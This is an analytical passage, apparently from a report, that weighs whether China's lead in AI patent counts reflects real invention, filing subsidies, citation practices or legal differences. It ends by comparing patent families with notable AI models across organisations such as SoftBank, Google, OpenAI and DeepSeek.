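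The premium is weaker evidence than it sounds. Kogan's method assumes that no patent is worth less than nothing, so every estimate is positive, even for a useless patent, and only the comparison between AI and other patents is informative. The method also divides a company's gain equally among the patents it receives on the same day, so an AI patent and a battery patent granted together get the same value. The premium must therefore come from differences between companies or between days. The formula includes the company's market value, so if large companies own a larger share of AI patents than of other patents, AI patents will look more valuable even if investors never read them. Fang and colleagues report simple averages, which do not rule this out. A share price could also rise because a patent helps the company qualify for government money.

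The sample is also narrow because it excludes patent owners that aren't listed on a stock exchange. These include Huawei, one of the largest owners of Chinese AI patents, and the universities that hold many of the rest. *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a brief on the study from Stanford's centre on the Chinese economy (SCCEI), says that the premium extends to patents held by universities, but share prices can't show that.

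The premium also doesn't show whether China has reached parity with the United States, because it compares Chinese AI patents with other Chinese patents. The average value of a patent was lower in China, which Fang and colleagues plausibly attribute to the smaller size of Chinese companies and markets. But the levels are hard to compare, because the American values are in 1982 dollars and the Chinese ones in 1990 yuan. The dates may also differ, since Fang and colleagues describe the window as centred on the grant in one place and, for China, on the patent's publication in another. If they mean the publication of the application, Chinese investors were reacting to the first news of an invention, while American investors were reacting to the grant of a patent on an invention they could already read about.

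### What private firms build on

Fang and colleagues used a different test, based on citations, for patents with unlisted owners. If the patents of universities and state-owned firms were worthless, private firms would have little reason to cite them. They report that Chinese private firms cite these patents with a combined "propensity" of 0.533, against 0.467 for the patents of other private firms. They conclude that private firms are more likely to build on inventions from the state sector than on each other's.

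That conclusion rests on a mistake in how the numbers are added. Fang and colleagues calculate a propensity by dividing one owner type's share of a firm's citations by that type's share of all patents. They then scale the results to add up to 1. There are three types of owner, so a firm with no preference would score 0.333 for each type and 0.667 for universities and state-owned firms combined. The combined score of 0.533 is below that.

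| Who is citing | Universities and institutes | Private firms | State-owned firms | Score with no preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese private firms, AI patents | 0.212 | 0.467 | 0.321 | 0.333 |
| Chinese private firms, other patents | 0.207 | 0.506 | 0.287 | 0.333 |
| American firms, AI patents | 0.475 | 0.525 | — | 0.5 |

Chinese private firms favour other private firms in their citations. After adjusting for how many patents each type of owner holds, they cite state-owned firms about 69% as often as private ones, and universities about 45% as often. The 0.533 figure is not a share of citations. If ownership in AI resembled the pattern Ostertag reports for critical technologies, at least three-quarters of private firms' citations to these three types of owner would go to private patents.

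The original argument still partly holds. The 69% citation rate suggests that private firms find some state-owned companies' patents useful enough to cite, and they cite them more in AI than in other fields. But American firms cite university patents about 90% as often as those of other companies, twice the relative rate in China. The evidence suggests that Chinese state and university patents are useful on the whole, but less useful to private firms than those firms' own work.

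### Forward citations

The United States is still ahead in forward citations, which are references to a patent in later patents. Researchers use them as a rough measure of influence. Stanford HAI counted citations to AI patent families granted between 2010 and 2024, and estimated how many families are never cited.

| Where the patent was first granted | Share of all forward citations to AI patents | Share still uncited after ten years |
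|---|---|---|
| United States | 51.9% | 19% |
| China | 29.8% | 44% |
| Japan | 6.9% | 32% |
| South Korea | 4.8% | 42% |
| Europe | 4.2% | 35% |

Stanford HAI sets the American 51.9% share of citations beside the country's 12.1% share of patents, but the two figures cover different periods. The 12.1% is for 2024 alone, while the citations go to patents from fifteen years, and the United States granted a much larger share in the earlier part of that period. Comparing the figures directly implies that an American AI patent receives almost eleven times as many citations as a Chinese one. Fang and colleagues' patent totals for 2010 to 2023 are nearly equal for the two countries, and on those totals the ratio would be only about 1.7. They define AI more broadly than Stanford HAI does, so the right ratio for Stanford HAI's patents is probably between the two.

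Those who think the Chinese lead is real reply that most Chinese patents date from the past few years, so later inventors have had little time to cite them. This is a good reply to the figures on citation shares, but a much weaker one to the figures on uncited patents, because Stanford HAI's method allows for a patent's age.

The method, called the Kaplan-Meier estimator, comes from medical research, where it measures how long patients survive. Here "survival" means remaining uncited. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patents are cited in their first year, which leaves 70% uncited. Another 200 are too new to follow any further, so the researchers drop them from the next step. If 100 of the remaining 500 receive their first citation in the second year, 80% of that group is still uncited, and the estimate after two years is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. A simple count would give 60%, because it treats the 200 newest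 patents as if they had gone the full two years without a citation.

China's 44% is therefore not just a result of its patents being young. But the figure depends on the assumption that new patents will fare like older ones, and only patents from about 2015 or earlier have reached their tenth year. China had far fewer AI patents then, and they may not resemble today's.

A better defence is that citation rules and habits differ between countries. American applicants must tell the patent office about relevant earlier work they know of, so American patents tend to have long reference lists. In many other countries the examiner supplies most of the references, and the lists are shorter. Inventors and examiners everywhere also favour patents from their own country, a pattern known as home bias. Together, the longer lists and home bias give American patents more chances to be cited.

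The effect could be large. If the two countries had equal numbers of AI patents and every patent cited only patents from its own country, American reference lists would need to be only 1.7 times as long as Chinese ones to produce the whole gap in citation shares, with no difference in quality. If the lists were equally long, however, home bias would help China, since most new AI patents are Chinese and would mostly cite Chinese work.

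South Korea's figure supports this defence. Its share of uncited patents, 42%, is almost the same as China's, yet South Korea is home to Samsung and few people describe its patents as low-quality. The United States is the exception in the table, which suggests that much of the gap comes from something specific to American patents. One possible cause is citation practice. Another is that Stanford HAI counts patents by the office that granted them, so the American figures include inventions that foreign companies thought worth protecting in the American market.

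NCSES's *Highly cited patents granted in artificial intelligence* (2026) corrects for some of this by adjusting citations for the patent's age, its field and the length of reference lists at the citing office. NCSES also waits at least three years before judging a patent, so the latest year covered is 2021. Stanford HAI's shares have no such adjustment and shouldn't be read as a measure of relative quality.

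Even without any correction, China keeps its lead in volume when uncited patents are excluded. If the patent families granted in 2024 follow the same pattern, about 55,000 of China's 98,000 will eventually be cited, against about 13,000 of America's 15,900, a ratio of more than 4 to 1. But a single citation is a very low bar, and the result changes when more citations are required.

### Patents that stay at home

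Filing abroad is a stricter test because it costs money. WIPO counted 3,297 international patent families among the generative AI families published in 2025, or about 9%. The number rose from 1,931 in 2023, but the share fell from about 14% because domestic filings grew faster.

WIPO attributes the low share partly to Chinese applicants, who file mostly at home. About three-quarters of the families, or roughly 28,700 in 2025, have inventors in China. Even if every international family in the world that year had been Chinese, fewer than one in eight Chinese families would have been filed in a second jurisdiction.

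In 2024, according to NCSES, inventors in Japan received almost 5,800 AI patent families worldwide and 2,700 AI patents at the US office. That is about one US patent for every two families, compared with one for every 41 for inventors in China. Japan also received more US AI patents in total than China did, with about a fourteenth as many families.

Japan's patent applications in all fields fell from 420,000 in 2005 to 300,000 in 2024, according to Japanese patent office figures that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng, 2026) relayed from Nikkei Asia. Koichi Sumikura, a professor of innovation policy in Tokyo, said Japanese companies had begun to concentrate on high-quality applications and that lower numbers were not necessarily bad, but he found the length of the decline worrying. Apparently, a country can fall in the rankings while its companies protect their best inventions as carefully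 as before.

Defenders of the counts again point to how recent the patents are, and this argument is stronger here than for uncited patents. Some families published in 2025 will become international as their owners file in more countries, and the fall in the international share since 2023 may partly reflect this delay.

Many Chinese patent owners also have no foreign market to protect. State Grid, which runs most of China's electricity network, had 1,144 generative AI patent families by 2025, and published 853 of them in the last two years of that period. China Southern Power Grid, another power company, had 622. For companies that do want to sell abroad, trade restrictions can make foreign patents less useful. NCSES also notes that American inventors may not patent certain inventions abroad if they affect national security.

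These replies show that a domestic patent isn't necessarily a poor one. They explain the whole difference from Japan less well, because Japan also has power companies and domestic software. The Chinese patent office itself includes patents with family rights abroad in its definition of high-value patents, according to Xinhua's *New-generation information technology* (2026). A fairer test than the American figures would compare Chinese and American patents at an office foreign to both, such as Europe's.

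### Who cites whom

If China had a clear technical lead, we would expect American inventors to cite Chinese patents heavily. Two of the main sources seem to disagree about whether they do. Stanford HAI writes that American filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite American ones far less. Fang and colleagues report that Chinese AI inventors rely more on American knowledge than American inventors rely on Chinese knowledge.

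The two studies counted different citations. Stanford HAI counted citations *to* AI patents, by patent family, for patents granted from 2010 to 2024. Fang and colleagues counted citations *from* AI patents to patents in any field, using individual patents granted up to 2023. If an American medical-device patent cites a Chinese AI patent, the citation can count in Stanford HAI's data but not in the AI figures of Fang and colleagues. If a Chinese AI patent cites an American patent on ordinary computer memory, the citation can count in the AI figures of Fang and colleagues but not in Stanford HAI's data.

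They also used different scales. Stanford HAI expressed each flow as a share of all citations, so countries with long reference lists produce large flows. Fang and colleagues calculated an index of relative reliance. For Chinese patents it is

(citations to US patents ÷ number of US patents) ÷ (citations to Chinese patents ÷ number of Chinese patents),

and for American patents the two countries change places. A value of 1 means that inventors cite foreign patents at the same rate as domestic ones, given how many of each exist.

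Both statements can be true. Suppose the two countries have the same number of patents. American patents make 1,000,000 citations, including 50,000 to Chinese patents, and Chinese patents make 100,000 citations, including 20,000 to American patents. Chinese patents then receive more than twice as many citations from the United States as American patents receive from China, which is consistent with Stanford HAI's sentence. But the index is 0.25 for China (20,000 ÷ 80,000) and about 0.05 for the United States (50,000 ÷ 950,000), so Chinese inventors rely far more on foreign work, as Fang and colleagues say.

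It is unclear whether the real numbers look like this, because Stanford HAI's chart gives a percentage for each country's total but none for the flow between China and the United States. Such a chart is also easy to describe backwards, because a citation points from the later patent to the earlier one, while knowledge moves the other way. Without figures for each direction, the sentence can't support much of a conclusion.

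One problem with the index is that it depends heavily on the number of Chinese patents. If half of China's patents were filler that nobody cites, removing them from the calculation would halve China's index and double America's, even though no inventor had cited anything differently. Some of China's apparent reliance on American work could therefore result from its very large number of patents.

Fang and colleagues also avoid this problem by comparing AI with other fields within each country, so the size of the patent stock cancels out. They find that Chinese AI patents rely more on American patents than Chinese patents in other fields do, while American AI patents rely less on Chinese patents than American patents in other fields do. This is the most reliable result in the dispute, and it suggests that Chinese reliance on American work, relative to American reliance on Chinese work, is greater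 in AI than in other fields. The broader claim that China relies more on the United States than the reverse is likely but less certain, and it remains unclear which raw flow is larger.

This counts against a Chinese lead in setting the direction for others. It doesn't show that China is far behind, because patents cite earlier work, so any country that started later will cite the one that started earlier. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, measured how long innovators take to replicate novel patents from other countries. Chinese innovators are nearly as fast as American ones, even in areas subject to strict export controls, while Europeans take more than twice as long to replicate American or Chinese breakthroughs in AI.

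## The view that the counts mostly record incentives to file

A country's patent total depends on how much people invent there and on how readily they file. Roughly,

patent families = inventions × share of inventions filed × families per invention.

Anyone who reads a count as a measure of invention assumes that the last two terms are similar in each country. Sceptics of the Chinese lead think they are much higher in China, where officials have paid for patents, set targets for them and rewarded people who held them. Most sceptics accept that Chinese invention has also grown, but they disagree with Lerner and colleagues about how much of the rise in filings that growth explains.

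### Reasons to file without a product

A company with nothing to sell can still use patents in bargaining. A phone or a software service may draw on thousands of patents with many owners, so companies often cross-license, meaning each lets the other use its patents. The company with the larger portfolio usually gets the better terms.

Patents also help a company defend itself, because if it is sued it can countersue a rival that infringes them. Google agreed in 2011 to pay $12.5 billion for the phone maker Motorola Mobility, in large part for its patents, at a time when Apple and Microsoft were suing companies that made Android phones. The number of patents matters because nobody can cheaply check thousands of them for the few they might infringe. Countersuing fails against a patent owner that makes no products, since it infringes nothing.

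Companies also file for patents with investors in mind. A start-up without revenue can point to its patents as a sign that it has some technology, and a large company can advertise its place in a patent ranking.

These motives exist in every rich country, so they inflate all the counts to some degree. The sceptics point mainly to state rewards, which have been much larger in China.

### How filing came to pay in China

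Local governments in China began subsidising patents at the end of the 1990s, when Beijing was worried about how Chinese companies would compete after the country joined the World Trade Organization. Shanghai started in 1999, and by 2007, 29 of 30 provinces had a programme, according to *Patent statistics*, a study of Chinese manufacturers by Dang and Motohashi (2015).

Some programmes covered all or part of the filing fee, and some covered the examination fee. Applicants kept this money even if the patent office refused the patent. Other programmes paid a reward when a patent was granted, from 500 yuan in Hebei to 15,000 in Tibet. The official fees for an invention patent come to a few thousand yuan, so applicants in the more generous provinces could make a profit just by obtaining a patent.

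Government targets also created pressure to file. The national five-year plan for 2011–15 set a goal of 3.3 invention patents per 10,000 people, and the next plan raised it to 12. Provinces and cities set their own goals and passed them down. In its *Notice of the China National Intellectual Property Administration on More Strictly Regulating Patent Applications* (2021), the patent office (CNIPA) complained that some local governments "blindly pursue quantitative indicators". It banned local governments from assigning filing quotas to companies and patent agencies, and from competing with one another over totals. The ban suggests these practices were not rare.

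Tax savings could matter more to a company than the subsidy. Businesses that qualify as "high-tech enterprises" pay corporate income tax at 15% instead of 25%, and owning intellectual property is one of the conditions. A qualifying company with a taxable profit of 10 million yuan saves 1 million yuan a year, far more than a handful of patents costs. It can also buy the patents from someone else. The 2021 notice told local offices to share information on suspect applications to prevent their use in fraudulently obtaining this status. It also told them to report shell companies that filed for patents but had no insured staff, paid-in capital or research spending.

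Universities and hospitals had their own reasons to file, because patents counted in promotions, grant reviews and institutional rankings. A patent could help a lecturer get promoted even if nobody used the invention. In June 2025, officials were still telling institutions not to make the number of patents a main condition in project reviews, professional titles or company certification, according to Huanqiu's *497万、8.4万、11.6万……专利审查从“统一节奏”向“精准供给”转变* (2025).

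### What the rewards did to numbers and quality

Long and Wang (2014), in *China's Patent Explosion and Its Quality Implications*, use a simple model of the decision to file. An inventor applies if

chance of grant × (value of the patent + reward) > cost of applying.

If applying costs 6,000 yuan and the chance of a grant is one half, a patent must be worth more than 12,000 yuan to justify filing without a reward. A reward of 5,000 yuan, paid on grant, lowers that threshold to 7,000. A reward above 12,000 makes it profitable on average to file even for an invention with no market value. The extra applications are for patents worth less than the original threshold, so average value falls as the number of applications rises. Examiners can't fully prevent this, because they check whether an invention is new and non-obvious and have no reason to assess its value.

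Long and Wang tested the model on 5.59 million Chinese applications from 1985 to 2010. Provinces adopted their promotion policies in different years, so Long and Wang could use a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a province that had just adopted a policy with the change over the same period in provinces that had not. Applications and grants rose after adoption, but average quality fell, judging by how often applicants withdrew and how often owners paid to renew their patents. Renewal is a useful measure because owners are spending their own money based on what they think the patent is worth.

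The design assumes that the provinces would have followed similar paths without the rewards, which is doubtful if officials introduced them where patenting was already rising quickly. The evidence on quality is also mixed. Provincial data for 1995–2010 have yielded the opposite result, with subsidies improving several quality indicators, though by less over time.

Dang and Motohashi had better data on companies. They matched patent records to a government survey of industrial firms and estimated how many patents a firm files for a given amount of research spending in the previous year, allowing for its size and industry. They then compared firms under different subsidy rules. In the published study, they put the effect of subsidies at more than 30% of the patent count. Their earlier working paper gave lower estimates, with subsidies raising a typical firm's applications by 23% and its grants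 by 26% in 2008.

The figure for grants is surprising, since one would expect examiners to reject many of the extra applications. In the working paper, Dang and Motohashi found part of the explanation in the wording of the claims. A claim to "a camera" covers more than a claim to "a camera with a steel housing, two lenses and a rubber seal", and each added noun makes the claim easier to grant and easier for a competitor to avoid. They counted the nouns in the main claims of about 60,000 applications and found that applicants wrote narrower claims where governments paid for granted patents. Subsidies for filing fees instead lowered the chance that an application would succeed.

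This may help explain why Lerner and colleagues found no fall in quality. A narrow patent can describe something new, in wording that reappears in later documents, and still protect very little. Lerner and colleagues also studied later years and a selected group of technologies, so both findings could be right.

The measured effects can be compared with China's lead in new AI patents, which is between about 3 to 1 and about 11 to 1, depending on the count. Dang and Motohashi also cite an earlier study by Li, which estimated the effect of promotion policies on the propensity to patent at up to 160%.

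| Assumed inflation of the Chinese count | A lead of 3 to 1 becomes | A lead of 11 to 1 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 to 1 | 8.5 to 1 |
| 160% | 1.2 to 1 | 4.2 to 1 |

Only the highest estimate combined with the smallest lead comes close to removing the gap. The comparison is rough because both estimates come from the 2000s and cover all technologies, and neither captures everything that tax status, promotion rules and targets may have added since. But for incentives to explain *most* of the lead in AI, their effect would have to be much larger than Dang and Motohashi found. The stock-market premium on Chinese AI patents is also weak evidence against the strongest form of the view.

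### What Beijing has changed since 2021

The 2021 notice ended all subsidies for patent applications by June of that year. Local governments could still support patents after grant, but only invention patents, and only up to half of the official fees. They could no longer pay for renewal or for patent agents. Xinhua's *China to end patent subsidies by 2025* (2022) reported that the remaining support would fall by at least 25 percentage points a year until it was gone.

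CNIPA also widened its definition of "abnormal" applications, which are those filed for a purpose other than protecting an invention. The definition already covered copied inventions and fabricated data. The office added applications beyond the applicant's evident research ability, related applications split up to hide their connection, and applications for complicated structures that do something simple. Offenders can lose fee discounts for five years and have to repay subsidies, and their abnormal applications can be deducted from official statistics.

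The National Law Review's *China’s National Intellectual Property Administration Issues Notice on Continuing and Strictly Regulating* (2022) reported that CNIPA had judged about 815,000 applications irregular in 2021. The office received roughly 5.2 million applications of all three types that year, so this was nearly one in six. *Per CNIPA, 43% of Chinese Patent Firms Have Submitted ‘Irregular’ Patent Applications* (Wininger, 2021) reported that more than 1,400 of the country's 3,253 patent firms had submitted irregular applications by late May.

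Irregular applications still made up about 10% of filings in 2025, according to China IP Law Update's *CNIPA Releases 2025 Statistics* (2026). That looks like an improvement, but the definition of an irregular application has changed. Grants of utility models, which are lightly examined patents, fell by 25% in 2023, 4% in 2024 and 27% in 2025, to about half their 2022 level. Grants of invention patents rose 13.5% in 2024, then fell 7% in 2025, to 971,930. CNIPA gave no reason for the fall, but China IP Law Update suggests that the crackdown may have contributed.

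Applications for invention patents rose from about 1.6 million in 2021 to about 1.8 million in 2024, according to WIPO's yearly statistics. If fee subsidies had been the main reason for filing, one would expect a drop.

Other rewards continued during the phase-out, however. Local measures described by The National Law Review offered grants for turning patented technology into standards, and grants to patent agencies that obtained more than 200 patents a year. *CNIPA's Notice on Cancelling Patent Subsidies*, a post on the specialist blog China IPR, points out that the 2021 notice built on earlier campaigns and did not deal fully with subsidies and similar distortions.

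China kept a national target but changed its form. The plan for 2021–25 aimed for 12 "high-value" invention patents per 10,000 people, and Xinhua's *Chinese mainland reaches 5.32 mln invention patents, trademarks close to 50 mln* (2026) reported that the figure reached 16. An invention patent can qualify as high-value simply by belonging to a "strategic emerging industry", and AI falls within one. The new target may therefore have weakened the incentive to file patents in general while strengthening it for AI.

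According to CNIPA's own survey, 87.4% of companies' invention patents in 2025 came from research and development, and 54.0% were in industrial use (GMT8 Press, *"China Patent Survey Report 2025" released*, 2026). About one company patent in eight came from another source, presumably a purchase in many cases. The 46% not in use are weaker evidence of remaining padding, because companies everywhere leave many patents unused.

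### AI filings after the subsidies

Chinese filings on generative AI grew fast after the subsidies for applications ended. WIPO found that the number of patent families published by inventors in China rose by an average of 64% a year from 2023 to 2025. Most of those published in 2025 date from 2023 or later, when applications were no longer supposed to be subsidized.

American filings grew even faster, by 92% a year, without any fee subsidy programme. This is a serious problem for the simplest version of the sceptics' view, in which applicants file to collect the subsidy. The most likely common cause of the growth is the boom that followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

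The growth is less of a problem for a broader version of this view. Support for granted patents was still being phased out, and the tax advantage and the high-value target remained. A constant bias also wouldn't show up in growth rates. If rewards had doubled the Chinese count in both 2023 and 2025, the growth rate between those years would be the same as without rewards, but both counts would be twice as high as they should be. So the recent growth is probably largely real, but the size of the lead is still open to doubt.

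Applications filed in 2026, the first year after the deadline for ending grant support, will provide a cleaner test. If Chinese AI filings don't fall much relative to American ones, subsidies can't have mattered much to them by then.

### SoftBank and the Japanese count

Japan is a simpler example of how filing decisions can change a national total. Its inventors had 398 generative AI patent families published in 2023 and 3,835 in 2025, and Japan overtook South Korea to reach third place. Most of that increase came from SoftBank, a telecommunications and investment group.

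WIPO counts 2,985 SoftBank patent families from 2014 to 2025, more than for any other owner. Only seven appeared before 2024. SoftBank filed nearly all the rest in 2023, and they became public in 2025.

Japan's average growth over the two years is

√(3,835 ÷ 398) − 1 ≈ 210% a year.

Without SoftBank's 2,978 recent families, 857 remain for 2025, and the result is

√(857 ÷ 398) − 1 ≈ 47% a year.

The second figure assumes that all the SoftBank families have inventors in Japan and came out in 2025, so it could be slightly too low. Even so, Japan grew the fastest of the leading countries with SoftBank included, but more slowly than China, the United States, Germany (85%) or India (63%) without it. Generative AI families doubled worldwide between 2024 and 2025, but without SoftBank they would have grown by about 85%.

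The company's founder, Masayoshi Son, took up inventing again in the autumn of 2022. In *CEO Message*, Son (2023) told shareholders that he had come up with about 630 inventions in eight months, most of them about superintelligent AI. Ideas often came to him in his sleep, and he would get up, write them down and send his team a photograph of the page. He expected that "most of them will turn out to be duds" but that a few would be real gems.

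Neither Son nor WIPO says that these inventions are the patents in WIPO's count, and the numbers don't match well. Even if Son had kept up the same pace until December 2023, he would have had only about 1,000 inventions, a third of the number of families. The numbers could match only if his team made several applications from each idea.

SoftBank also collected ideas from its staff. In May and June 2023, a contest on uses of generative AI drew about 52,000 suggestions in ten days. By December the total had passed 110,000, according to SoftBank's slides for Japan's economy ministry. The timing means the contests could have led to some of the patent applications, since those published in 2025 under the usual 18-month rule would mostly date from July 2023 or later. However, no published record connects the contests to the patents.

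WIPO links the filings to SoftBank's wider move into AI, which includes large data centres, a Japanese language model and a big investment in OpenAI, which itself rarely files patents. That move explains why SoftBank wanted AI patents, but it is very unlikely that the group's research capacity grew more than 400-fold in a year. A decision to file on many more ideas better explains the jump.

Some of the patents may still prove valuable. In Japan, an application lapses unless the applicant requests examination within three years of filing. For most of SoftBank's applications that deadline fell in 2026, so the share it chose to have examined will be an early sign of how much it values them.

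### American law and the American count

In the United States, the main distortion may lower the count instead. American courts don't allow patents on abstract ideas, including mathematics. Under the two-step test the Supreme Court set out in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014), a judge or examiner asks whether a claim is directed to an abstract idea and, if it is, whether the claim adds something inventive. Running the idea on an ordinary computer doesn't qualify. Since a neural network is a set of mathematical operations on a computer, AI claims can have trouble passing this test.

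Economists at the US patent office reported in 2020 that, in the 18 months after *Alice*, applicants in the affected technologies became 31% more likely to have an eligibility rejection in the examiner's first response. New guidance in January 2019 then reduced the likelihood by 25%. These figures cover only rejections, and nobody can count the applications that companies decided not to file. But the office usually publishes an application before the applicant learns whether it will get a patent, so if the odds are poor, keeping the method secret is often the better choice.

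The law moved in two directions in 2025. In April, the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, decided *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*, a dispute over using machine learning to schedule events and television broadcasts. The court held that applying generic machine learning to a new kind of data is not eligible for a patent unless the machine learning itself is improved.

The patent office made eligibility easier to establish. In August 2025 it told examiners to reject a claim as ineligible only if that was more likely than not, and not merely because the case was close. In September, a review panel that included the office's director, John Squires, threw out an eligibility rejection in *Ex parte Desjardins*. The application, from Google DeepMind, described a way of training a model on new tasks without losing what it had already learned, and the panel treated this as an improvement in how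 the model works. The office made the decision binding on its examiners in November and added it to their manual in December.

A DeepMind application filed years earlier can therefore be granted in 2026 without any new research. If American AI grants rise in 2026, some of the increase will be due to the change in policy. Most applications that the new policy encouraged won't become public until 2027 or later. The office's guidance doesn't bind the courts, which may later invalidate some of these patents under *Recentive*, but the patents will stay in the count for the year they were granted.

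According to Stanford HAI, the American share of AI patent grants peaked in 2015, the year after *Alice*. China's growth would have lowered that share anyway, and the number of American grants kept rising. Still, the United States probably trails in patents partly because the law led companies to keep some inventions secret.

### Drafting with AI

Language models can now write much of a patent application, which used to take a specialist many hours. In Long and Wang's model, this lowers the cost of applying, so it should bring in more applications for low-value inventions, as a subsidy does.

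There is little direct evidence that drafting applications with language models has raised the totals. Chinese rules treat an application as abnormal if a computer generated most of the invention at random. Guangdong University of Finance and Economics passed that rule on to staff in *关于规范专利申请行为的通知* (2025) and required them to get internal approval before filing. But China already had a rule against randomly generated product designs in 2017, before language models could draft a patent, so the current rule shows only that officials have long expected this kind of abuse. Better evidence would be a jump in applications per inventor at organisations that adopted drafting tools early, compared with similar organisations that did not.

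### Why grants divided by applications is not a success rate

People sometimes judge the quality of a country's applications by dividing the patents granted in a year by the applications filed that year, but the two numbers cover different groups of inventions. In Dang and Motohashi's Chinese data, patents were granted an average of 3.87 years after filing, so most of those granted in 2008 came from applications made around 2004.

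If a constant share *p* of applications eventually succeeds, after a delay of *L* years, and applications change at a yearly rate *g*, then

grants this year ÷ applications this year = *p* ÷ (1 + *g*)^*L*.

If half of all applications succeed after a four-year delay, the ratio of one year's grants to the same year's applications still depends on how fast applications are growing. The ratio is about 18% when applications grow 30% a year, as Chinese domestic filings did from 1999 to 2009, and about 122% when they shrink 20% a year.

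The error is especially misleading when a government changes its subsidies. New subsidies raise applications at once but grants only years later, so the ratio drops and quality seems to fall. When the subsidies end, applications fall while older ones are still turning into grants, and quality seems to recover. Dang and Motohashi avoided the problem by following each year's applications for four years, by which time 83% had received a decision. This method gives a real success rate, but not yet for AI applications from 2024 or 2025.

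Faster examination also distorts the yearly number of grants. CNIPA cut its average review time for invention patents from 20 months at the end of 2020 to 15 months in 2025, according to China Daily's *China Reports Rise in Patents and Stronger IP Enforcement* (2026). To do that, it had to decide about 65 months' worth of applications in 60 months. This alone would have made annual Chinese grants about 8% higher on average, even with no increase in inventions or filings.

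## The view that frontier capability lies outside the patent record

Someone who says that a country "leads in AI" may mean that it patents the most inventions, has the most capable models, or has companies and public services that get the most done with AI. A country can be first in one of these and well behind in another.

The dispute over subsidies and padding is about the quality of Chinese AI patents. A separate objection is that even good patents may not show who has the best models. On this view, most of what a developer needs to know to build a frontier model never appears in a patent application, so even a perfect count of valuable patents would miss it.

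### Why frontier developers file so little

A company that finds a better way to train a model doesn't have to patent it. Trade secret law in most countries protects information that is valuable because others don't have it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it confidential. The owner files nothing, and the protection lasts as long as the information stays secret. It doesn't stop a rival from discovering the same method independently.

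Developers can protect large models through secrecy because customers rarely see inside them. Customers send requests over the internet, while the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) stay on the developer's servers. According to Stanford HAI, developers offered 45 of 2025's 95 notable models this way and released 80 without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time of several of their largest models.

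A patent on a training method would also be hard to enforce. Suppose one laboratory patents an order for feeding data to a model, and a rival copies it. The copying happens inside the rival's data centre and may leave no trace in the finished model, so the patent owner might struggle to get the evidence it would need to sue. A patent on a text-editing feature is much easier to enforce, because anyone can check for the feature by opening the rival's product.

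OpenAI's patent filings fit this view. WIPO counts 35 as of late 2025 and describes them as covering product-level inventions, such as multimodal interfaces, code generation and text editing, rather than the basic design of the company's models. WIPO interprets this as a sign that OpenAI still relies on trade secrets and speed.

Patenting has drawbacks even when a patent can be enforced. The application discloses the method to every competitor, including those in countries where the applicant has no patent. A training method may also be obsolete before the patent is granted. Some of a laboratory's most valuable assets can't be patented because they aren't inventions. These include cleaned datasets, model weights and records of failed experiments, and a competitor would learn a great deal from any of them.

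Secrecy has weaknesses too. Researchers change employers, and California, where many of the American laboratories are, generally doesn't enforce agreements that bar them from joining a competitor. Outsiders can also work backwards from a finished model. In *Is DeepSeek's intellectual property protection sufficient to counter potential risks?*, the patent lawyer Liang (2025) points to distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, and advises the Chinese developer DeepSeek to patent whatever others could reverse-engineer and keep the rest secret. If reverse engineering gets easier, frontier developers may file more patent applications, and their patent counts would rise without any change in what their models can do.

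### Counting the filings of the frontier laboratories

Patent counts for the specialist laboratories are small, and sources disagree about them. Three sources give 35 for OpenAI but seem to count different things. Lu, Ma and Zhao (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of DeepSeek and OpenAI*, found 35 published applications in 21 patent families by February 2025. WIPO's 35 is the total as of late 2025. *IFI Insights* (2026), published by IFI Claims, which sells patent data, gives 35 for 2025 alone, 27 of them in the United States.

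IFI Claims says its figure counts applications filed in 2025. Many of those were still unpublished when it reported in July 2026, so it probably counted applications published in 2025 instead. If so, OpenAI had up to 70 published applications by the end of 2025, and WIPO's total was out of date. Even 70 is very few for the developer of ChatGPT.

IFI Claims found eight Anthropic patent applications worldwide in 2025. PARAT, a tool for tracking companies' AI activity, shows none between 2014 and 2024. GreyB, a patent-research firm, lists 38 Anthropic patents in four countries, but at least 22 of them date from 2017 to 2020, before Anthropic existed. Anthropic may have bought these older patents, or GreyB may have matched some to the wrong owner, but either way they are not evidence of what Anthropic's researchers invented.

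IFI Claims found nothing for xAI, whose founder, Elon Musk, once said that "patents are for the weak". It also found nothing for DeepSeek, but it probably missed some filings. Lu and colleagues found 17 published DeepSeek applications in 14 families by February 2025. Liang found 19, seven of them granted, all in China and none in the name of DeepSeek's main company. They belong to related firms controlled by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, including the investment firm High-Flyer. In April 2025, TechNode's *DeepSeek files patent for smarter more efficient AI data collection* (2025) reported that a company with DeepSeek in its name had applied for a patent on finding high-quality web pages for training without overloading websites.

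DeepSeek's patents differ in kind from OpenAI's. Lu and colleagues describe them as covering computing infrastructure tasks, such as allocating processors in a cluster, moving data between them and reading files quickly. DeepSeek has therefore patented some of its methods for running large training jobs, making it a partial exception to the usual practice among laboratories of keeping such methods secret.

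But DeepSeek did not patent the ideas that made it famous, according to Liang. These include multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for long texts, and group relative policy optimisation, which uses less computing power to train a model by trial and error. DeepSeek described these ideas in research papers, which makes it hard for anyone else to patent them, but it withheld its training data and training code. A frontier developer can therefore have few patents because it keeps its work secret, because it publishes it, or, like DeepSeek, because it does some of each.

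Google DeepMind is harder to isolate because Stanford HAI's model counts include it under Google, and the patent rankings give a figure only for the parent company.

### Patents and models, organisation by organisation

The table compares WIPO's count of generative AI patent families with Stanford HAI's count of notable models, which comes from the research group Epoch AI. A dash in a model column means the organisation is outside Stanford HAI's list of twenty, so it had at most one notable model in 2025 and at most ten over the longer period.

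| Organisation | Generative AI patent families, 2014–2025 | Notable models, 2025 | Notable models, 2014–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | 2,985 | — | — |
| Tencent | 2,702 | — | — |
| Ping An | 2,240 | — | — |
| Baidu | 1,902 | 1 | 13 |
| State Grid | 1,144 | — | — |
| Alphabet (Google) | 1,083 | 12 | 191 |
| Microsoft | 865 | — | 42 |
| Alibaba | 805 | 11 | 25 |
| Nvidia | 497 | 2 | 29 |
| OpenAI | 35 (filings) | 19 | 59 |
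| Anthropic | Outside the top 25 | 7 | 13 |
| xAI | Outside the top 25 | 5 | — |
| DeepSeek | Outside the top 25 | 4 | — |

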